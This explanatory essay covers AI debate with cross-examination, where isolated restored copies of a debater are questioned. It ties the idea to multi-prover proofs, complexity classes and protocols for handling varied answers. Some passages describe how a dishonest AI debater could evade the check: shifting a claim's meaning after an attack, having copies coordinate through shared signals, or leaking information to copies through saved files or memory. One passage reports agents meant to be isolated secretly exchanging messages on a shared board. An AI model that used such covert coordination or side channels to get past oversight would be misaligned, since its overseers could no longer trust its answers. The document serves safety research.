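Adding cross-examination to the usual experiments might not reveal much. Most of the experiments that Shah and colleagues review use QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that Michael and colleagues used, and ambiguity caused few of the wrong verdicts there. A better test would compare AI debates with and without restored copies, using problems like the icebergs, where the debaters have to explain unfamiliar concepts to the judge.

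## Why the questioned copies must not share information

Such a comparison would mean little if the restored copies could find out what happened later in the debate. The copies are no more honest than the current debater, but they can't tailor an answer to an attack they have not seen.

A reader who commented on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues used a word-guessing game to explain why the copies must not share information. One player thinks of a word, and the other asks questions to narrow it down. If the first player remembers the questions, he never has to settle on a word. When the guesser gets close, the first player can switch to another word that fits everything he has said. He can also give whichever answer leaves the most words open. For example, if he has said his word is an animal and the guesser asks whether it barks, he says no, because that rules out little except dogs.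 The guesser can't catch him because his answers never contradict each other.

Now suppose he has a partner who sees only the private notes he made at the start of the game, and the guesser can ask the partner for the word. The player can no longer switch words, because the partner will name whatever word is in the notes. But the guesser has to ask for the word itself. If she just asks whether there is one, the partner can say yes even if the notes contain only a plan to pretend there is.

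### Suspects in separate rooms

Complexity theorists studied this kind of questioning long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes two provers with unlimited computing power who try to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts, neither can send the other messages or see the other's conversation with the verifier.

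The paper compares the provers to two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks questions they could not have anticipated. If they claim to have had dinner together, he might ask each of them who sat nearer the door. If they were really there, both can remember, but if they invented the dinner and forgot to agree on the seating, the second has to guess what the first said. The suspects can still prepare a lie beforehand, but in separate rooms they cannot revise it together as the questions come in.

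Ben-Or and colleagues also use separation to make a prover commit to a bit, a single 0 or 1, which stays hidden until the verifier asks for it. Earlier methods hid the bit with encryption, which relied on an unproved assumption that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. With two provers, it works like this:

1. The provers secretly share a random number, which is 0, 1 or 2.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and tells only the first prover the result.
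3. On heads, the first prover adds the bit to the shared number. On tails, it doubles the shared number first. It divides the total by 3 and sends the verifier the remainder.
4. To reveal the bit, the second prover tells the verifier the shared number, and the verifier works backwards.

Suppose the shared number is 1 and the bit is 0. The first prover sends 1 on heads and 2 on tails. To convince the verifier that the bit was 1, the second prover has to claim that the shared number was 0 on heads, or 2 on tails. It doesn't know how the coin landed, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess gives a result that is neither 0 nor 1. Ten repetitions reduce its chance of changing the bit undetected to 1 in 1,024. But if the second prover learned the results of the coin tosses, it could always change the bit undetected.

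Isolation also works for longer questioning. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved that questioning isolated provers is as powerful as consulting a complete list of answers written before the questioning begins. The answers on such a list are fixed, whereas a single prover can adapt its later answers to its earlier ones. Their verifier puts each question to a new group chosen at random from a large pool of provers, so no prover answers more than one question. It rejects the proof unless the whole group gives the same answer. The list consists of the answer most provers would give to each question. A different answer is accepted only if everyone in the group belongs to the minority, and for a group of ten the chance of this is below 2% on each question.

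Isolated provers can convince a verifier of the answers to a very large class of problems, called NEXP. An examiner who puts one question to ten restored copies does something similar, but she can't insist that all ten agree, because language models vary their answers by chance.

### Giving the copy the right context

A single language model can take the place of two separate copies if we remove the earlier messages from its context. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that this takes fewer resources than running several copies.

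The same paper also uses isolated copies to produce a random number that neither debater controls. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one copy picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other copy picks. But if one copy could see the other's number, it could choose its own to produce any result.

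Even after messages are removed, a copy can learn something from the question itself. If the examiner asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it, the copy can infer that she has noticed the ambiguity. A capable copy might also guess how the debate will go. But neither helps the copy much if the examiner asks before deciding which claim to attack.

One can also remove too much. Many models reason privately before they reply, and standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem this causes. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses its letters. The researchers had language models act as the host, and after some guesses they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular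 word that fitted the letters so far. A host with a fixed word should confirm that word and reject the rest.

Standard chat models failed this test regardless of their size. A model could fail by confirming several words, or by denying the word it had just revealed in another branch. Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model that sees only the public conversation can't reliably pass. If the conversation fits two different words, the model has the same information whichever word it picked, so it can't give the different answers the two words require. Models that kept a private memory between turns stayed consistent.

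Without that memory, the model behaves like the slippery player in the word-guessing game, even though it has no plan to cheat. The same could happen to an honest debater who settles on an exact meaning for "displacement" in her private reasoning, then writes a short claim that leaves it open. If her restored copies see only the claim, they may give different meanings, and she will look dishonest. The experimenter therefore has to save the private reasoning up to the claim and give it to each copy. A dishonest debater's saved reasoning may contain a plan for dodging questions, but he had to make that plan before he saw the attack.

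### Two substitutes for human debaters

People can't forget the last half hour of a debate on request, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for use with human debaters. In good-faith backtracking, a debater stops the debate when her opponent gives an answer she did not expect. They go back to the round she was asking about, he confirms how he will answer, and they replay the debate from there, so she can choose her moves knowing what he will say. When they get through a debate without going back, she has correctly predicted every answer she wanted to use, which has the same effect as making him commit to those answers in advance.

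A losing debater could keep sending the debate back indefinitely, so this works only if both people respect the spirit of the rules. They also have to tell each other enough about their arguments that the answers rarely surprise them. The person playing the dishonest debater may therefore deceive the judge but has to be honest with his opponent about what he meant. Barnes and colleagues think this is acceptable when the aim is only to imitate a mechanism that should work for machines. But such a trial can't test whether the mechanism would still work if a debater also tried to cheat on the procedure.

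The other substitute relies less on good faith. Each side is a team of two, and one member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. The debaters can write notes about what they mean, which both of them see but the judge does not. If the examiner suspects that her opponent has fitted an answer to the later debate, she can challenge it:

1. His partner comes back, reads the debate and notes only up to the passage in question, and answers the same question.
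2. Her partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers without being told who gave which.
3. If her partner correctly picks out the answer from his partner, her team wins the debate.

The two answers should be hard to tell apart if he answered honestly, but if he changed his meaning to suit the later debate, her partner should be able to tell which answer came from someone who had not seen that debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected it to have problems.

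Readers soon found several problems with these challenges. The challenger's partner has a 50% chance of being right by guessing, so any team that expects to lose should challenge at once, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw, because a challenge made without good reason should have almost no chance of winning. A challenge also leaks information, because the partner reads the whole debate. A debater caught between two conflicting answers could call a challenge to let her partner see which one to give later. If the rules allowed only one challenge per game, the dishonest team might use it up early to stop the honest team from using it.

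A commenter suggested dropping her partner and allowing only yes-or-no questions, so that she would win whenever her opponent and his partner gave different answers. That removes the lucky guess, but she could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well disagree. The commenter had in mind harder versions of the puzzle about a tree falling in a forest. Another reader pointed out that her partner had been useful for deciding whether a difference matters, as when one person says "dog" and the other says "canine". Simply comparing the answers doesn't settle that. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem, but she would catch fewer tricks with them.

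His team could also agree to say yes to everything. The organisers might randomly reverse the question, asking one of them whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not, but this fails if the team can tell which version is reversed. The commenter who had proposed yes-or-no questions replied that an examiner who suspects this strategy can word her question so that a yes helps her own case and hurts the team's.

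Most of these problems come from using a second person as the copy. The experimenter can restore a model without telling any other player what has happened in the debate, and no partner has to guess. But obscure questions remain a problem, because two honest copies of a model may also answer them differently.

### Agreeing without communicating

Separated copies can still coordinate because they run the same model on the same context and are likely to reason in the same way. They might all independently choose the same evasive answer. They could even agree on a choice that looks random. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of university course notes, explains that team members who cannot talk can use a shared signal such as a clock. Each member feeds the time into the same random number generator, so they all get the same plan. Copies of a debater could use the number of letters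 in the disputed claim instead of the time.

This keeps the dishonest debater from contradicting himself, but it also gives the honest debater a fixed meaning to attack. He would do better if his copies could agree on a reading that she could not predict, but she runs on the same model and can count the same letters. Barnes and colleagues assume that she knows at least how likely each of his answers is.

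One commenter doubted that copies would know each other so well. If he and a copy of himself raced to solve different puzzles, he would spend all his time on his own and learn nothing about the other. Two debaters might likewise concentrate on their own cases. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as the model, like two heads on one body, but was fairly uncertain about this.

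Private reasoning makes prediction even harder. Suppose the dishonest debater privately chooses a reading by a method his opponent can't reproduce. His restored copies need that reasoning to answer properly, so they all know which reading he chose, but she has to ask. Cross-examination still works because it only requires that the answer was fixed before her attack.

### The rock-paper-scissors worry

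Each debater has an incentive to agree with its own copies while surprising an opponent that is also a copy, and this could make training unstable. Barnes and colleagues think the game may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by switching. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium, in which both players choose at random.

In one example, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and all four players are copies of each other. Both members of a team must make the same move or the team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team knowing. If a team always plays rock, its opponents can always play paper. If its members each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Against opponents who both always play rock, the random team would win one game in nine and lose seven in nine. A team therefore does better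 by settling on one move, but the other team can then switch to the move that beats it, and so on.

The claim that there is no equilibrium assumes that partners can switch strategies together. If all four players choose at random, no player gains by switching alone, because a player who always plays rock still has a partner who moves at random. This is a Nash equilibrium. But two partners who both switch to rock do gain. Training changes all copies of a model together, so the random equilibrium would probably not last.

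Schulman and Vazirani studied the general problem in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*. With one player on each side, a zero-sum game has the same value whichever side reveals its strategy first. With teams of two or more whose members act independently, the order can matter, and the team that commits last then has an advantage. When each player has two possible moves, that advantage can be as large as 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) for teams of k players. This is 0 for single players and 1 for pairs, and it approaches 2 as the teams grow.

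Even where a Nash equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding one is "PPAD-complete", which means that a fast method that always worked would also quickly solve a whole family of problems for which no fast method is known. Equilibria are much easier to find in two-player zero-sum games. The result concerns the hardest games, so a particular debate may be easier.

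In training, the model might learn to give "the iceberg" one reading, then learn as the opponent to exploit that reading, then switch to the other reading and repeat the cycle. Its success at defending such claims would rise and fall without its answers improving. This worry mainly concerns dishonest play. An honest debater with a sound argument doesn't need to surprise anyone, so if her arguments reliably win, the cycle gives the model no reason to abandon honesty. The danger is greater early in training, when honest arguments may still lose, or on questions where the judge is easily confused. Barnes and colleagues raised the problem but did not test it.

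Letting each debater keep private notes might help. If partners secretly share a random choice, they can always make the same move without being predictable, and the team game becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors between two sides. The honest debater would be less able to predict her opponent, but she could still question his copies.

### Agents with files and lasting memory

Restoring a debater's earlier context removes its knowledge of later rounds only if the context is its entire memory. Many AI agents can write files, search the web, run programs and save notes for later sessions. Suppose a debater makes a claim in round two and, after seeing an objection in round four, saves a note about which interpretation of the claim to defend. A copy restored to round two could read that note and use it to answer, even though the experimenter had removed all later messages from its context.

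The experimenter therefore also has to restore the files and saved memory to their state when the debater made the claim. The copy should still see anything the debater had read by then, because the claim may depend on it. If a web page has changed since, the copy needs the old version. If the copy leaves a file behind, the current debater may learn what the examiner asked and prepare for her next move. A copy that can read a clock can also work out how much time has passed since its claim, and so roughly how far the debate has gone.

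METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised shared board.

Ben-Or and colleagues make the verifier responsible for ensuring that the provers can't communicate. In a debate, someone has to check the system the copies run on. The judge can't rule out communication by reading the transcript, because copies that secretly share information will give consistent answers, just as honest ones would.

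## What cross-examination adds in complexity theory

If restored copies can't share information, a judge who relies on their answers should be able to settle harder questions than he could in a plain debate. Barnes and colleagues claim the gain is large, at least in theory. Plain debate can settle the problems in the class PSPACE, and they argue that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class that isolated provers can reach.

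Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets longer. If a problem has length n, the number of steps in a polynomial-time method grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An exponential-time method may take 2^n steps or more. When n is 100, n³ is one million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns |
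| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Colouring the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points match |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves |
| NEXP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time | The colouring puzzle with 2^n points, where a short rule determines which points are linked |

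Each class contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe that each is larger than the one above it, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P or that NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

In these results, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. The online essay *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines a training method as reaching a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, there is a polynomial-time way of judging under which any model that plays optimally gives the right answer. The judge doesn't need to be able to verify that answer, because the model is assumed to play optimally and a wrong answer would have lost. According to the essay, debate reaches only NP without this assumption, because the judge can then accept only what it can check.

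### Why plain debate stops at PSPACE

A polynomial-time judge can read only a transcript of polynomial length. A computer could therefore work out who wins with best play by trying every possible transcript, one at a time, reusing the same memory. This would take exponential time but only polynomial memory, so every problem that plain debate can settle is in PSPACE.

Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE because the debaters can repeatedly halve a long computation. Suppose a program runs for 2^n steps but uses little memory, so a debater can write down its whole state (everything in its memory at one moment) in a short message. The dishonest debater gives the wrong final state, and he must also give the state halfway through. At least one half of his account must then be wrong, and the honest debater chooses that half. He gives the state at its midpoint, she chooses again, and after n rounds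 they are left with a single step that the judge can check. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one of 2^100 steps takes 100.

This stops working when the state is too large to fit in the transcript, because the debater can only describe it roughly and many exact states fit his description. According to Barnes and colleagues, the first round still causes little trouble. The starting state and the claimed final state are both exact, and in their example only one middle state follows from the start and only one leads to the claimed end. These two middle states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater can ask for that bit and then choose a half.

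In later rounds, the dishonest debater may have described the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch only roughly. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if no reading fits both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, he can then choose a reading that makes that half correct. The same thing happened in the iceberg example, but there the term had only two readings, and here there are more than she could rule out with any polynomial number of questions.

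### How restored copies reach NEXP

With cross-examination, the honest debater can question copies of her opponent from the start of the debate, before he knew which half of the computation she would challenge. She might ask for bit 12 of the program's state at step five billion. If the copies give one answer more than half the time for every bit at every step, the more common answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down.

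The dishonest debater's claimed result is wrong, so a record that ends in that result must contain at least one false step. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest debater can find a false step without asking about every bit. She then debates as if her opponent had published the record. In each round she challenges a half of the remaining record that contains a false step, until only one step is left.

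A single step of a computation depends on only a few bits, so the judge can read all of them. The dishonest debater has to state their values. If he gives the values in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If he changes any of them, the honest debater asks fresh copies of him for that bit until one gives the value in the record, then shows the judge the contradiction.

She probably won't have to ask many times. Suppose a copy gives the answer she needs, the value in the record, 60% of the time. The chance that five copies all fail to give it is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so five questions succeed about 99% of the time. Even if the rate is only 51%, five questions succeed about 97% of the time and ten succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

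The dishonest debater might try to avoid having a stable answer. Barnes and colleagues work through only the case in which the copies favour one answer, and otherwise rely on the general point that the honest debater can show the judge any inconsistency. But a bit has only two values, so the copies must give one of them at least half the time. If they are split evenly, the honest debater can put either value in the record, and five questions will produce that value at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^5, about 97%.

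Suppose a network has no valid colouring, but the dishonest debater says it has one, and each copy of him picks a colour for point 7 at random. If his opponent asks whether the point is red, two-thirds of the copies say no. The same happens for green and blue, so according to the record, the point has no colour. She then asks him to name its colour. If he says red, she asks five copies whether it is red, and the chance that at least one says no is 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6%. Inventing a new answer each time therefore doesn't help him, provided that honest debaters never vary their own answers.

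So far, this covers long computations in which every step follows from the last. NEXP also includes problems with exponentially long solutions, such as a colouring of 2^n points. A debater who says that a solution exists has to let his copies answer questions about both the solution and the computation that checks it. If there is no solution, any supposed record of one contains a mistake. If there are several solutions, an honest debater has to choose one, such as the first in alphabetical order, so that all her copies describe the same solution.

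Barnes and colleagues link to a separate proof, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, which one reader found hard to follow and asked to see stated in standard textbook terms. As the title suggests, a debater and his copies can be thought of as a team whose members cannot confer. Demaine and Heroor's lecture notes, *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014), place team games with hidden information in NEXP if the number of moves is bounded. This suggests that cross-examination can't go beyond NEXP when debates have limited length.

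### The multi-prover theorem

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two isolated provers are enough for a verifier to check any claim in NEXP. Both provers may lie and no opponent argues against them, so the verifier has to detect lies through its own questions.

In the colouring puzzle, the verifier could pick two linked points at random and ask each prover for the colour of one. He could also sometimes ask both about the same point, to check that they are describing the same colouring. But if the colouring is wrong at only one of 2^100 links, he will almost certainly never pick that link. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem by having the provers encode the solution algebraically, which spreads any mistake so widely that a few random questions are likely to find it.

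A debate doesn't need the encoding, because the opponent can point to the bad link. The judge then asks one copy for the colour at one end of that link and another copy for the colour at the other end. A single copy answering both questions could always name two different colours, but isolated copies have to answer from the same colouring to be safe.

This makes debate more suitable for questions that depend on human judgement. The algebra requires an exact mathematical description of how to check a solution, and nobody has such a description of how a person decides whether a paragraph is misleading. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail if the check relies on a black box, which people can question but not look inside. Competing provers avoid this problem, but someone has to find the mistake, whereas the verifier in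 the multi-prover theorem can catch two liars without help.

### Debate when the honest side has limited time

In the NEXP argument, the honest debater has to find one false step in an exponentially long record. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for rules under which she can win with a realistic amount of work. They measure how much work a debate takes by the computing time the honest debater needs, the computing time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge asks an oracle, which stands for human judgement. The honest debater has to win within her time limit even if her opponent has unlimited time.

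One definition of debate with cross-examination has two parts. First, both debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. Second, the judge may look up just the parts of the transcript he needs instead of reading all of it.

Suppose a program solves a problem in T steps, and its questions to the oracle have length l. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a debate with cross-examination can then settle the problem at the following cost:

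- An honest debater needs O(T log T) time.
- The judge needs O(l log T) time.
- The judge asks the oracle O(1) questions.

O(...) means "at most some constant multiple of", so O(1) is a fixed number of questions, no matter how long the program runs. An honest debater therefore does only slightly more work than it takes to run the program once. The honest side always wins if the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, as the theorem assumes.

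The debate itself is very short:

1. One debater writes out the entire computation, including the answers it expects the oracle to give.
2. The other debater names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step, asking the oracle if necessary. If the step is right, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the second does.

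The judge only has to decide whether the disputed step follows from the earlier entries, not whether those entries are true. If every step followed from the ones before it, the final answer would be right, so a record with a wrong answer must contain at least one step that does not follow. An honest opponent can find such a step by running the program herself and finding the first place where the two records differ. If the record is correct, any accusation fails because every step follows.

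Suppose a program takes a million steps and keeps 10,000 characters of notes in its memory. With the halving method, the debaters produce about 20 snapshots of those notes, and the judge has to read some 200,000 characters. If one debater instead writes out the full record, the other can name a single step, such as step 618,204, in 20 bits, and the judge only has to read that step and the few entries it uses. For a program of a billion steps, naming a step would take 30 bits, and the judge would still check just one.

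The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which explains the paper, describes a more realistic task. A researcher asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding studies with clear methodological flaws. Having experts check every study would be expensive, so the model lists its decisions and predicts what an expert would say about each study. Its opponent challenges the exclusion of one study, and an expert checks only that study.

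The same rules work when the model has to find the solution itself. It first writes its proposed solution, then a record of the steps that check it. Both must be short enough for the model to write, so this case is closer to NP than to NEXP.

The paper calls this protocol cross-examination, but the protocol uses only the second part of the definition, which lets the judge skip most of the transcript. Nobody questions a restored copy, because the debater has written everything down and can't change it later. The paper uses copies elsewhere, to produce random numbers. The theorem about a million-step record is therefore not direct evidence for the 2020 device, in which the copies answer questions about things the debater never wrote down.

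### Publishing a record, hashing it or questioning a copy

The simplest way to keep a debater from changing a long record is to publish all of it, as the first debater does in the protocol above. This can mean storing and sending a lot of text, but anyone can look up any line, and the debater can't deny having written it.

If the record is too long to publish, the debater can commit to it with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows how to find two texts that produce the same string with a good hash function. The debater can publish the string, keep the record, and reveal it later. If even one character of the record has changed, its string won't match the published one.

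He can also reveal a single step without sending the whole record. He hashes every step separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which he publishes. To reveal one step out of a million, he sends the step and about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The judge uses them to recompute the final hash and compares it with the published one. At 256 bits each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

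In refereed delegation of computation, someone hires two outside computers to run the same long program and needs only one of them to be honest. If their results differ, a referee asks each for a hash of its memory at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the computers first disagreed in the second half; otherwise, they first disagreed in the first half. The referee keeps halving the disputed part in this way. For a million steps, about 20 comparisons narrow the dispute to one step, which the referee runs himself. This is the same procedure as the halving debate, except that each side sends a hash of the state instead of the state itself, so the state no longer has to fit in the transcript.

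Hashing works only if the debater cannot find two records with the same hash, and a debater with unlimited computing power could find them. The debater also has to work out the whole record before hashing it, which is impossible if the record is exponentially long. With restored copies, nobody has to prepare a record beforehand, because the copies answer only the questions the examiner asks.

More importantly for the ambiguity problem, a hash fixes the words of a claim but not their meaning. The dishonest debater could have hashed his sentence about the iceberg and still chosen its meaning later. A restored copy, by contrast, can answer a question that nobody had thought of when the debater made the claim.

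When a debater has an exact record, such as the output of a program, publishing the record or its hash is safer than relying on copies of the debater. The record then stays fixed even if the copies find a way to share information. Copies are more useful when the disputed detail was never written down.

### How much the judge has to read

If the debaters do write everything down, the judge may need to read very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict, which they call a problem's debate query complexity.

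A computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of simple parts called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads only that gate's number, output and two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

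The judge can't do much better than this. The first bit he reads can send him to either of two places next, and each further bit doubles the number of places he could reach. With 20 bits he could reach only about a million places, so he has to read about 20 if the answer can depend on any one of a million input bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who picks places at random and accepts some errors can save at most about three bits.

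They also prove that the judge can settle everything in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. The result also holds for PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the judge gets a short hint that depends only on the length of the problem. In the proof, the debaters argue about the judge's own reasoning. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate. One of them then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have made after reading the transcript. The other points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks one gate.

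Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That is somewhat optimistic, because their upper limit depends on the size of the circuit. If checking a million-bit input takes a trillion gates, the limit is 43 bits. That is still tiny, and nobody is likely to prove soon that a particular problem in NP needs much more than the minimum. A proof that a problem needs even log n + 6 bits would show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for such problems is about 5n.

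These numbers count bits, but a person can't judge a claim about icebergs by reading 23 bits of it. He has to read whole sentences, and often earlier parts of the debate, to know what the claim means. The result shows that the number of places he has to check can stay small, but it doesn't show that each place will be easy to understand.

### Where real models differ

The judge in that proof is a known circuit, so a debater can write out the judge's computation step by step. Nobody can do this for a person, and the inner workings of a large language model are too opaque for a debater to use in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a human judge or a language model would have to read. They also assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, whereas *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) limits them to polynomial time. They leave it to experiments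 to test whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

The 2023 theorem requires less of the honest debater, but she must still predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be right. If experts consistently overlook a certain kind of flaw in studies of caffeine, both debaters can predict this, and the debate will reproduce the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to some questions, but they do not prove that it can.

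The theorem also assumes that a person could judge every step of the computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that a model may reason in steps that make no sense to people. If human judgement is itself a computation, one could in principle translate the model's reasoning into steps a person can follow, with only a polynomial increase in length. But even that increase may be far too large in practice. If the translation squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, which is more than the model can write out.

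A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* made a more general objection. He argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, but that these training methods would solve such problems if the models played optimally. He concluded that real models can't play optimally, so a proof that assumes they do can't establish that they are safe. Someone replied that complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas people and machines have fixed resources. He said he could solve a small puzzle of an NP-complete type (among the hardest in NP) but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. He also said he trusted a learning algorithm more if someone had proved that it would find the best strategy given unlimited resources.

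The reply is a good reason to prefer rules that at least work in theory. Cross-examination removes a weakness of plain debate that better debaters can't fix, because even they can't fit a huge state into a short transcript. But the proof doesn't show how well a debater has to play before honesty becomes the winning strategy.

The ambiguity problem is also simpler in the formal argument than in practice. The state of a computer program is a list of bits, so the honest debater knows every question she could ask, and each has only two possible answers. There is no such list for the meaning of "displacement", so she has to think of the right question herself.

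## Telling a contradiction from ordinary variation in answers

Even when the question is good, an honest debater's copies can disagree by chance. Her opponent may cross-examine too, and Barnes and colleagues let him show the judge whichever of about ten answers hurts her most.

### Ten chances to find a slip

If each copy of the honest debater has a 5% chance of contradicting what she says in the debate, an opponent who questions one copy will probably find no contradiction. If he questions ten, the chance that none of them contradicts her is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so he finds a contradiction about 40% of the time.

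Suppose the dishonest debater never settled on a meaning, and 30% of his copies contradict the meaning he is defending. If she questions ten copies, the chance that all of them support him is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so she catches him about 97% of the time.

Asking a question ten times exposes nearly every dishonest debater of this kind, but it also makes a contradiction weaker evidence of dishonesty. If the examiner asks once, the dishonest debater has a 30% chance of contradicting himself and the honest one has a 5% chance, so a contradiction is six times as likely from the dishonest debater. If the examiner asks ten times, those chances rise to 97% and 40%, and a contradiction is only about 2.4 times as likely from the dishonest debater. After seeing a contradiction, a judge who started out undecided should be 86% sure of dishonesty in the first case and 71% sure in the second. The transcript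 shows the same single exchange in both cases, so the judge can't tell from it which figure applies.

The examiner can also ask about more than one claim. If he puts each of five questions to ten copies of an honest debater with a 5% slip rate, and the slips are independent, she contradicts herself at least once 92% of the time. A single contradiction is then almost no evidence of lying, yet the judge may be working under a rule that anyone he catches lying loses the debate.

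The argument that cross-examination reaches NEXP avoids this difficulty by assuming that honest debaters never vary their answers. The rules for a real model have to allow for some variation.

### Showing the judge a count

The simplest change is to tell the judge how many copies disagreed with the debater, instead of showing him one that did. He can then ignore a single odd answer and object only when there are several. The table uses the same slip rates of 5% and 30%.

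| Copies questioned | Disagreements needed | Honest debater wrongly caught | Dishonest debater caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 20 | 4 | 2% | 89% |
| 30 | 5 | 2% | 97% |

With thirty copies and a threshold of five, the judge catches the dishonest debater as often as before and almost never catches the honest one by accident. This takes more computing time but hardly any of the judge's attention, since he reads one question, the main answers and a number.

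The experimenter has to do the counting, because an examiner who did it herself could run several batches and report the worst, or try twenty wordings of the question and report the one that confused the most copies. The examiner should therefore have to commit to the wording before any copy answers, and the transcript should record how many other questions she tried.

Counting the copies' answers also distinguishes cases that look the same in a single exchange. Suppose thirty copies each say what "the iceberg" meant, and the debater now says that it includes the air. If 28 copies say it meant only the ice, the debater has changed what he means by the term. If the copies split evenly, he never had a definite meaning for it. If 29 copies include the air and one does not, that one probably made a mistake. In all three cases, an examiner who can choose which answers to show can present a copy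 that contradicts the debater.

The experimenter could instead turn off the randomness, so that each copy always picks its most likely next word. An honest debater would no longer lose because of one unlucky run. But cross-examination is supposed to expose debaters whose copies would otherwise split 51 to 49, and without randomness these debaters would look just as firm as those whose copies all agree.

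### When two wordings conflict

Counting disagreements requires first deciding which answers disagree. A program that only checked whether the words matched would treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction, although both can be true of the same animal.

"Dog" and "canine" do not mean quite the same thing, because wolves and foxes are canines too. If a debater said "dog" and his opponent has since shown that the animal is a wolf, the debater gains a lot by saying he only meant "canine". The change matters only if his argument needs the animal to be a dog.

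A common test is whether each answer follows from the other. If both do, they mean the same thing. If only one does, as "canine" follows from "dog", the other answer is more specific. If they cannot both be true, they conflict. The second case is the hardest to handle, because a debater who retreats to a vaguer claim never contradicts the original one.

Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false or unsupported things, have written instructions for making such comparisons automatically. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), a judge model compares a passage with a reference text and answers "yes", "no" or "neutral". *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the judge to accept a reasonable paraphrase, summary or abstraction of the source, as well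 as a reply that declines to answer. These rules are sensible for checking a summary against a document, but in a debate they would excuse both the retreat from "dog" to "canine" and the refusal to answer.

What two answers imply for the disputed step is often easier to compare than their wording. Suppose one copy says that the iceberg's displacement is "the part under the waterline", and another says it is "the water the iceberg pushes aside". A judge who knows little physics can't easily tell whether these agree. But the examiner can ask both copies whether the displacement increases when the air escapes. It does if only the ice counts, but not if the air counts as well. If one copy says yes and the other says no, the difference in wording matters.

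*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that does something similar automatically. It starts with a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation for that answer. The system breaks the explanation into simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and uses them to write yes-or-no questions. For each question, it works out the answer that the explanation implies. A checker then compares this with the model's actual answer.

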